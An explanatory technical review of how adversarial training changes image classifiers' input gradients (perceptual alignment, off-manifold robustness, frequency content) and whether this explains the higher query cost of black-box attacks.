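# Input gradients of adversarially trained image classifiers and the query cost of black-box attacks

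## What are input gradients, adversarial training and query-based attacks?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image whose pixels have been changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier choose the wrong class. Adversarial training, the best-established defence, trains the network on adversarial examples made against that same network. Networks trained this way have different input gradients (the derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel), and an attacker who can only send them images and see their outputs needs many more queries to fool them. The change in the gradients may cause this increase, or it may have little effect if the attacker needs more queries mainly because a robust network's mistakes lie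 further from the original image.

### Scores, gradients and margins

An image with $d$ pixel values is a point $x$ in a $d$-dimensional space. With three colour channels, $d$ is 3,072 for the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class test set, and 150,528 for the thousand-class ImageNet at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier turns $x$ into a raw score, or logit, for each of $K$ classes, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that add up to one.

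A loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct class $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, which is near zero when the network gives the correct class almost all the probability. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value, so one can print it as an image. Its large entries mark the pixels that affect the loss most strongly, which is how Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, read it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out:

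$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

The loss gradient is a weighted sum with one term for each wrong class. Each term is the gradient of that class's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score, multiplied by the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. When the network assigns almost all the probability to the correct class, every weight is close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero even though the scores still change with the pixels.

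The perturbation budget ε caps the size of the change $\delta$ that an attacker may add, and its value is meaningful only when the norm is given. The ℓ2 norm measures size as Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm measures it as the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74.

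The margin is an estimate of how far an image lies from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Write $m$ for the gap between the correct class's score and its strongest rival's, and $w$ for the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the correct one. If the network behaves like a linear function close to $x$, a perturbation $\delta$ closes $w^\top\delta$ of the gap. The shortest perturbation that closes all of it points along $w$, as Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, derive:

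$$\delta^\ast = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|\delta^\ast\|_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}.$$

That length is the ℓ2 margin. For an ℓ∞ budget, the gap is divided by the sum of the absolute entries of $w$ instead. Doubling every score doubles both the gap and the gradient and leaves the margin unchanged, so a small gradient alone does not make a network hard to fool. The estimate ignores any curvature between the image and the boundary.

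### Training against an attack

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on clean images, and yields a standard model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed a harder problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

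The inner maximisation is an attack, a search within the budget for the change that does most harm. The outer minimisation trains the weights to withstand it. Solving the inner problem exactly for a deep network is out of reach in practice, so the method approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

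Each step computes the input gradient, moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies $\Pi$, which brings the result back inside the budget. (With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs.) The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

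In each round of training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took a batch of images, moved each to a random point within an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255, and ran seven PGD steps of size 2. They then updated the weights once, using the perturbed images with their correct labels. Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training because the perturbations depend on the current weights, so each batch needs its own seven steps. Under Danskin's theorem, a step against the weight gradient at the worst perturbation also lowers the outer objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate worst cases. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

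Their network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean test images after ordinary training. After adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and it still classified 45.8% of the images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. These figures date from 2017, but the cause of the drop in clean accuracy is not specific to that network. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A classifier that combines the weak features can exceed 99% accuracy. But an attacker can reverse all of those weak correlations with tiny changes, and they prove that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. Adversarial training on this problem makes the classifier stop using the weak features, which lowers its clean accuracy somewhat.

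### Robust accuracy and how to measure it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no adversarial example within the budget. A weak attack can miss adversarial examples and so overstate robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

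AutoAttack contains three white-box attacks, which use the model's gradients, and one attack that does not. Two of the white-box attacks are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. One of these replaces the cross-entropy loss with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, which avoids the rounding problem described above. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so PGD made no progress. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to show that the model was not robust. This is called gradient masking, where the gradient is useless to an attacker but the model is still vulnerable. AutoAttack has become the usual test of robustness, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the robust accuracy of more than 120 defences under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack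 Ensembles* (2022).

### What an attacker can see

White-box attackers have the model's weights and can compute its gradients exactly. Black-box attackers can only submit images, and each submission is a query. In a score-based attack, they receive the score of every class, while in a label-only attack, which many papers call decision-based, they receive only the predicted class. Some black-box attackers also have a surrogate, which is a model of their own whose gradients they use as a guide to the target's.

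*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the standard score-based attack as a loop. The attacker proposes a changed image within the perturbation budget, queries the model, and keeps the change if the gap between the correct class's score and its best rival's has shrunk. The attack succeeds when the gap turns negative and fails if the attacker runs out of queries first. Label-only attackers can't see this gap, so they usually start from an image the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

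Most papers average query counts only over successful attacks, so an attack that fails on the hard images can appear to need few queries. A query count therefore means little without the attack's success rate and its cap on queries.

### What a gradient costs in queries

A score-based attacker can recover the gradient without seeing it. Nudge the image by a small step $h$ along some direction $v$ of length one, and compare the losses, which the attacker can compute from the scores:

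$$\frac{L(x+hv,y)-L(x,y)}{h} \approx \nabla_x L \cdot v .$$

This finite difference estimates the gradient's component along $v$. If $v$ changes a single pixel value, that component is the pixel's entry in the gradient. A smaller $h$ makes the estimate more accurate until numerical error dominates the difference.

Estimating the full gradient takes one query for the unchanged image and one for each dimension, or 3,073 queries on CIFAR-10 and 150,529 on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives 268,204 for Inception v3, an ImageNet network that takes larger images. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), one of the first attacks of this kind, used a more accurate formula that queries on both sides of the image along each dimension, so it needs two queries per dimension. These queries estimate the gradient at only one point, and a PGD-style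 attack needs a new gradient at every step.

Attacks on standard models need far fewer queries than estimating a full gradient does. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help fool the model. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, on every image the network had classified correctly. It took 73 queries on average, about one two-thousandth of the number needed for a single full gradient. On Inception v3, it averaged 197 queries and failed on 0.3% of images.

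Part of the explanation is that a rough gradient is enough. Ilyas and colleagues gave the attacker the correct sign of the gradient at a random 20% of pixel values and random signs at the rest, and one step at the same budget still fooled the network on more than 60% of ImageNet images. To first order, such a step achieves only a fifth of what the true gradient's signs would, so the margins of most of those images must have been small compared with the budget. An attacker can also guess some of the gradient's structure in advance, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar entries and gradients at successive steps of an attack point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Ilyas and colleagues built both regularities into their search on Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ budget and a cap of 10,000 queries. This cut the average number of queries from 1,735 to 1,117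 and the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6%.

### The hypothesis of shared directions

Attackers would gain still more if the gradients of different images had directions in common. The idea goes back to *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which computed a single perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks and added it unchanged to images not used to compute it. The perturbations changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255, and they changed the predicted class of 78% to 94% of the images, depending on the network. The paper also found that most of the directions perpendicular to the decision boundary near many different images lay in a small number of dimensions.

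Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) made the idea exact in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. They scale each image's gradient to length one, form the covariance matrix of these vectors over many images, and let $s_k$ be the sum of its $k$ largest eigenvalues. If $s_k$ is large for some $k$ far below $d$, the corresponding $k$ eigenvectors span a subspace where an attacker can find a good part of most gradients. A random subspace of the same size captures only about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of a gradient's length. "Low-rank" here describes the gradients of many images taken together, not the rank of one gradient laid out as a grid of pixels.

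The hypothesis under test is that query-based attacks on standard models need few queries because the gradients of many inputs share a few directions. Under this hypothesis, adversarial training increases the number of queries needed by removing that sharing.

There is decent evidence that low-dimensional structure exists and that attackers can use it. *QEBA* (2020), a label-only attack, generates random perturbations as small images and enlarges them smoothly, assuming that a large part of the gradient lies among such smooth patterns. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), a subspace of seven dimensions out of 784 accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations, while a random subspace of the same size accounted for almost none. However, an attack that needs few queries is not always evidence that images share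 such directions. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen pixel values out of about 150,000. By their formula, a random choice of that size should capture only a tenth of the gradient's length. Success with so little of the gradient points to small margins more than to directions shared across images.

There is less evidence for the second half. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) stacked the adversarial perturbations of many MNIST handwritten digits and extracted the five strongest shared directions. Random perturbations built from those five directions fooled a standard model on 36% of images. The same procedure fooled an adversarially trained model on 1.7% of images, and that model's adversarial perturbations were spread over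 more directions. Gupta and colleagues concluded that robust models lack shared directions. The wider spread supports this conclusion, though only for one small network and one easy dataset. The fall from 36% to 1.7% is much weaker support, because a model with larger margins would resist perturbations of a fixed size even if its gradients shared as many directions as a standard model's.

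## Why do the gradients of robust models resemble the image?

People first noticed the change in robust models' gradients by viewing them as images. A standard model's gradient looks like static, while a robust model's gradient shows the outline of the dog or truck in the photograph. Researchers call gradients that show such features perceptually aligned. If alignment by itself increased the number of queries needed for an attack, it would be a third possible cause of the increase seen in robust models, alongside the loss of shared directions and the larger margins.

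### What the gradients and large perturbations look like

Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that merges some of its animal classes into a few broad groups. They plotted the loss gradient for individual images, only rescaling the values and clipping outliers. The standard networks' gradients had no pattern a person could make out, while the robust networks' gradients followed the edges of the object. Determining how much of the standard networks' gradients is high-frequency content requires a separate measurement.

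Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD far beyond the training budget. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the robust network had trained against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.314, and the attack could go up to 4.7, about 15 times as far. On Restricted ImageNet, the limit was 1 in training and 40 in the attack. The standard networks' adversarial examples still looked like noisy copies of the original, but the robust networks' examples often looked like members of another class. They took this as evidence against gradient masking, since following a robust model's gradient could change the image in a meaningful way. They judged the images by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

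Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small pixel changes that people also ignore, so it has to rely on features people can see. Part of the mechanism is visible in linear classifiers, where the gradient of the score is the classifier's weights. When trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, a standard linear classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one gave those pixels none. This explains why the clutter is missing, but not why the rest of a deep network's gradient traces an object.

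The effect is not peculiar to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for it under randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big].$$

The averaged classifier's prediction is guaranteed to stay constant within some ℓ2 distance of the image. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and ran PGD towards a chosen class with an ℓ2 budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noise samples at each step. The resulting images resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network, while an ordinary network gave only grainy versions of the starting image. With σ = 1, PGD tended to produce one coherent instance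 of the target, and with σ = 0.25 it scattered pieces of the target over the image.

Averaging may account for part of this result. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so smoothing would remove some visual noise from any network's gradient, robust or not. Networks trained with a penalty on the length of the gradient provide clearer evidence, because their training involves neither averaging nor attacks and their gradients also align with the image. Both main explanations draw on experiments with such networks.

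### Alignment and distance to the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put a number on the resemblance. With $\Psi$ for the score of the predicted class, they define alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla \Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla \Psi(x)\|_2},$$

which is the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient.

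Alignment and margin are equal in the simplest case, a two-class linear classifier that predicts from the sign of $x \cdot z$, with no constant term. The margin is the distance from the image $x$ to the decision boundary, $|x \cdot z| / \|z\|_2$. This is also the alignment, because the gradient of the score is $z$. For an image of a given norm, the boundary is therefore farther away when the gradient points more nearly along the image.

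Deep networks keep some of this. If a network uses ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) and has no bias terms, doubling the pixel values doubles every score. Every score of such a network equals $x \cdot \nabla_x z_k$, by a theorem of Euler's. The gap $m$ between the correct class and its rival is then $|x \cdot w|$, where $w$ is again the gradient of the score difference, and the margin $m/\|w\|_2$ equals the alignment between $x$ and $w$. Real networks have biases, which add a term $\beta$ to the gap, so the equality becomes a bound:

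$$\frac{m}{\|w\|_2} \;\le\; \frac{|x \cdot w|}{\|w\|_2} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and fine-tuned a series of ImageNet ResNet-50s, varying the strength of a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient. They measured how far 1,000 images per network lay from the decision boundary. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance on ImageNet, but rose and then levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, the first-order margin closely tracked the distance found by a strong attack.

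Within a single ImageNet network, however, an image's alignment did not visibly correlate with its distance from the boundary, while on MNIST the correlation was strong. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to non-linearity, since alignment and distance must agree in the linear case and an ImageNet network is much further from it. As the penalty grew, the alignment term's share of the right-hand side of the bound rose from under 0.55 to almost 0.85 on ImageNet, so the networks were becoming more like the linear case.

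The measure is a poor proxy for the resemblance people see. It changes when the pixel values are shifted or normalised, and its values are small. A CIFAR-10 image with every pixel value at one half has a length of about 28. In a network without biases, a margin of 1, which is large for CIFAR-10, would mean a cosine of only 0.036 between that image and the gradient, about twice the typical value for a random direction. A cosine that small would not suggest that two pictures look alike. People see a resemblance because the gradient's edges fall where the image's edges are, and an inner product of raw pixels barely reflects this.

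### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) assumes that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, the data manifold, inside the space of all pixel arrays. At any image, some directions run along the surface toward other plausible images, and the rest leave it toward images with unnatural noise. A gradient that lies along the surface should look like a plausible change to the picture.

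Their first theorem links this to robustness. Split the gradient of a score $f$ into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and add a little random noise $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel value. To first order,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big] \approx \sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|_2^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big] \approx \sigma^2 \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|_2^2,$$

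where $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the noise that leaves the manifold. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A model is therefore relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. The theorem is close to an identity, and the substance lies in the claim that robust training produces this insensitivity.

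Srinivas and colleagues start from the best possible classifier, the Bayes-optimal one, which uses the true likelihood of each image under each class. With equally common classes, its probability for class $i$ is $p(x \mid i) / \sum_j p(x \mid j)$. The densities are zero off the data manifold, which leaves the classifier undefined there, so they define it using slightly noisy data. The gradient of this ratio is a combination of the gradients of the class densities, which run along the manifold. Some of the image may also carry no information about the class, such as a background that is equally likely behind a cat or a dog. They call this part the distractor and the informative part the signal. The distractor contributes the same factor to the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the optimal classifier's gradient is zero there. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that gradients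 look aligned to people if and only if they lie on the manifold of the signal.

Real networks are not Bayes-optimal. Adversarial training favours gradients along the image manifold only when combined with the classification loss, since on its own it treats all directions equally. To first order, the worst ℓ2 perturbation of length ε raises the loss by ε times the length of the gradient, so adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty on that length. A network needs some gradient along the manifold to tell classes apart, so shrinking that part lowers accuracy. It needs none off the manifold, because the training images never vary in those directions, so the penalty can remove that part without lowering accuracy. This is exact in a linear model, where weight decay leaves only weights that are combinations of the training images. Without the penalty, gradient descent does not change the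 part of the random initial weights that is perpendicular to the data, and that part stays in the gradient as noise.

The same reasoning shows why alignment and margins tend to increase together. The off-manifold part of the gradient doesn't help separate real images, but it makes the gradient longer, and the margin is the score gap divided by that length. Suppose that 99% of the squared length of $w$ lies off the manifold and that training removes it without changing the score gap. The gradient becomes a tenth as long, the margin becomes ten times as large, and the remaining gradient looks like an image.

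Srinivas and colleagues tested the account on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, using gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training at many strengths. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them), then measured how much the classifier's output changed when they added noise along or off those directions. In networks with little or no regularisation, off-manifold noise changed the output more than on-manifold noise did. With more regularisation, the effect of off-manifold noise fell while the effect of on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Past some point the effect of on-manifold noise fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. All the training methods showed this pattern.

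To measure alignment without relying on human judgment, they compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which pixel changes make a noisy image more natural. They scored the match with LPIPS, a standard measure of perceptual similarity. Alignment rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. On a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, the most robust networks likewise lost both accuracy and alignment.

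This is the better of the two explanations because it predicts which part of the gradient should vanish, and the measurements agree. Its proponents acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must produce off-manifold robustness, and that the diffusion model is only a proxy for the optimal classifier. The proxy also describes whole images, including the background, so the similarity scores cannot separate the signal from the rest of the data. To test that separation, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a known distractor. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

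### Training for alignment instead of robustness

If robust training aligns gradients, then one can ask whether aligning gradients makes a model robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a term to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x z_k,\, g_k(x))\big).$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is a target direction that should make the image $x$ look more like class $k$. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so the term doesn't directly reward small gradients. Training uses only clean images. Etmann and colleagues had warned that the alignment penalty they suggested also shrinks the gradient, which would make it hard to tell whether alignment or the smaller gradient caused any gain.

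Three of the targets were crude. Each pointed from the image towards a representative of class $k$, which was a single arbitrary training image, the average of all the class's training images, or the nearest image of that class. The fourth came from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes class $k$ more likely is the model's estimate for images of class $k$ minus its estimate for images in general. Ganz and colleagues checked by eye that large perturbations of the trained networks showed features of the target class, and then ran AutoAttack. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

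| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to nearest neighbours | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
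| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The best of these networks, trained without adversarial examples, came within about five points of the robust accuracy of ℓ2 adversarial training at the ℓ2 budget used in that training. At twice that budget, it reached 30.4%, against 18.8% for adversarial training. Raising λ made the networks both more aligned and more robust. On STL, which has larger images but only 5,000 for training, the network aligned to the diffusion model reached 66.0% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, while neither adversarially trained network exceeded 46.3%. Alignment lowered clean accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 15 points below that of the standard ResNet-18.

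So training for alignment does produce robustness, and AutoAttack is a hard enough test to rule out most gradient masking. But alignment may still work by enlarging the margin. Ganz and colleagues also trained small networks on a synthetic two-dimensional problem, where the boundary is easy to draw. In that experiment, at least, the alignment term enlarged the margins, moving the boundary from close to the data to well away from it, and accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 75.5%.

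The class-average result also bears on shared directions. Its target for class $k$ is $r_k - x$, where $r_k$ is the class's average image. Subtracting the correct class's target from a rival's cancels $x$ and leaves $r_{\text{rival}} - r_y$, which is the same for every image with that pair of classes. If a network's ten gradients equalled their targets up to one common factor, the score-difference gradients of all its inputs would lie in a subspace of at most nine dimensions. But the cosine term fixes only the gradients' directions. If their lengths aren't proportional to the targets' lengths, a multiple of $x$ stays in the difference, and each score-difference gradient would lie in ten shared dimensions plus the direction of its own image. The training may therefore push the network towards the kind of sharing that supposedly makes standard models easy to attack, yet the network became much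 more robust. This is only a weak hint against the idea that a model has to lose its shared directions to become robust, because we can't tell from the robust accuracies how closely the network met its targets or how long its gradients were.

An earlier attempt, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019), gave weaker results. It proposed JARN, which borrows from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. JARN replaces the produced image with the classifier's loss gradient, after a small adaptor network has adjusted the gradient's pixel values. The classifier then trains both to label images correctly and to have gradients that the discriminator classifies as training images.

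On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, JARN kept 15.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 0% for the standard network and 45.9% for the adversarially trained one. JARN also adds random noise to its training images, and training with that noise alone gave 7.5%, so about half of the gain may come from the noise rather than from alignment. A penalty on the gradient's length gave 0%. The 15.5% is probably too high, because JARN's accuracy fell from 50.0% after five PGD steps to 27.6% after ten and 15.5% after twenty, and was still falling when the test stopped. The adversarially trained network lost only 1.4 points between ten steps and twenty. Chan and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on other networks worked less well than direct attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking, but they did not run AutoAttack or any query-based attack.

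They suggest that gradients which must look like natural images come from a smaller set, which leaves an attacker fewer paths to follow. This is speculation, and it conflicts with the conclusion that Gupta and colleagues drew from MNIST, where robustness was associated with a wider spread of perturbations.

### Aligned gradients with small margins

Alignment and robustness come apart most clearly at small training budgets. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked each network with ten-step PGD:

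| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 4/255 | Accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks visibly resembled the image, including those of the network trained at 1/255. PGD with a budget of 32/255 turned cats into dogs and trucks into cars on these networks, but produced only noise on the standard network. The network trained at 1/255 was no less accurate on clean images than the standard network, and it had almost no robustness at the usual budget of 8/255.

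Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks only on species labels, then had them locate birds in photographs. The standard network's box matched the true one in 60.4% of cases. Adversarial training at the smallest of three perturbation budgets raised this to 77.9%, but the largest budget raised it only to 69.9%. This pattern fits the intermediate peak that Srinivas and colleagues measured, although the bird test measured localization rather than gradient alignment. Visible alignment seems to need only a little robustness, and adding more doesn't keep improving it.

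Most robust models have both aligned gradients and large margins, so comparing them with standard models can't show which of the two raises the query cost more. A network trained at 1/255 helps separate them because it has the alignment without most of the margin, though its 34.3% at 4/255 shows that its margins are still well above a standard model's. A fair test would run the same score-based attack on this network and a standard one, using images on which their margins are equal, and compare queries and success rates. If the attack still needed more queries on the aligned network, alignment or something that accompanies it would be raising the query cost.

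This resemblance could either reduce or increase the number of queries an attack needs. An attacker always has the image, so if the gradient follows the image's edges, the attacker can guess part of the gradient without any queries. But gradients that follow the image differ from one image to the next, which makes directions learned on other images less useful.

The existing robustness figures do not settle the question. PGD has no query cost in the relevant sense, and although AutoAttack includes Square Attack, its results don't include the number of queries that attack needed. Ganz and colleagues come somewhat closer with two simple attacks that use random noise and need only the predicted class. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the network aligned to a diffusion model kept 42.6% accuracy and the ℓ2 adversarially trained one kept 29.9%. When the attack blended the image with uniform noise,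 they kept 34.3% and 35.0%, respectively. But both networks have aligned gradients, their margins were not matched, and the results are success rates without query counts.

### Aligned gradients in work from 2026

By 2026, researchers were using alignment as a tool in neighbouring fields. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) search for counterfactual explanations, which are small, meaningful changes to an image that would change a classifier's answer. Formally, this is the same optimisation problem as finding an adversarial example, and which of the two results depends on how the size of a change is measured. Zaher and colleagues measure it by how much the change moves the internal features of a robust network. They draw a path through the images of a generator, from the original to an example of the target class, and shorten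 it under this measure. They then pull the path's endpoint back towards the original while the classifier still gives the new answer. They use the robust network only to measure distance, and the classifier they explain is a standard one.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attacks that use a face classifier's weights to reconstruct recognisable faces of people in its training data. They cite Srinivas et al. and Ganz et al. to explain why robust classifiers leak more: if a model's gradients point along meaningful facial features, an attacker searching through a face generator can follow them. The adversarially trained models' gradients did trace the eyes, nose and mouth. This alignment would help the attacker, but unlike a black-box attacker, this one has full access to the weights.

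Measured alignment, though, predicted leakage poorly. A regression on clean and adversarial accuracy, fitted to a few types of model, predicted leakage in the remaining types with a pseudo-R² of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.085 for an alignment score. That score measures alignment with the generator's images along the path of one particular attack, so it differs from the similarity that Srinivas and colleagues measured, and some of its weakness may come from the attack. One defence's gradients visibly traced the face even though the usual attack recovered the right person in only 10.5% of reconstructions. That rate rose to 69.2% after Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and raised its learning rate.

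## In what sense are those gradients less noisy?

A robust model's gradient looks cleaner than a standard model's, but "less noisy" can mean three things. The gradient may have less high-frequency content, which is detail that changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. It may change less when the input changes slightly, which means the loss has less curvature. Or it may be shorter. These properties can occur separately. For example, if a linear classifier's weights form a fine checkerboard, the gradient of its score looks like static but is identical at every input, and halving the weights halves the gradient's length without changing its pattern. The distinction matters for query cost because each property affects an attacker's gradient estimates differently.

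### High-frequency content

The usual tool for measuring frequency is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns. For a row of $N$ pixel values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the weight of pattern $k$ is

$$X_k = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},$$

with $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $\lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N}$ for the rest. Pattern 0 is constant, and pattern $k$ goes through $k$ half-waves across the row, so the last one nearly alternates from pixel to pixel. For a whole image, one transforms the rows and then the columns. The patterns are perpendicular and have length one, so the squared weights add up to the squared length of the original. This makes it possible to say what share of a gradient's squared length, or energy, lies in any band of frequencies.

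Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, applied the DCT to the gradient of the top class's score on images under PGD attack and averaged the result over each validation set. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, the gradient was mostly at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved it towards low ones. In standard networks for ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet, it was already at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated it further. Attacks restricted to one frequency at a time showed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, the standard network was most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and the robust one to low-frequency attacks, while on ImageNet and TinyImageNet the overall trend across frequencies was the same for both kinds of network.

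The gap also appears in later measurements on ImageNet, but it is milder there. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the spectra of PGD perturbations for two vision transformers of the same design. The standard transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but more on middle frequencies than the adversarially trained one. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, computed a high-frequency ratio for each of 12 ImageNet models. The ratio was 0.55 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.31 and 0.35 for two robust ones. For ViT-B transformers, it was 0.37 for a standard model and 0.17 for a robust one. The ratio compares logarithms of magnitudes, so 0.55 does not mean that 55% of the energy is at high frequencies. The standard ViT-B also scored almost as low as one of the robust ResNet-50s, so the ratio depends on architecture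 as well as training.

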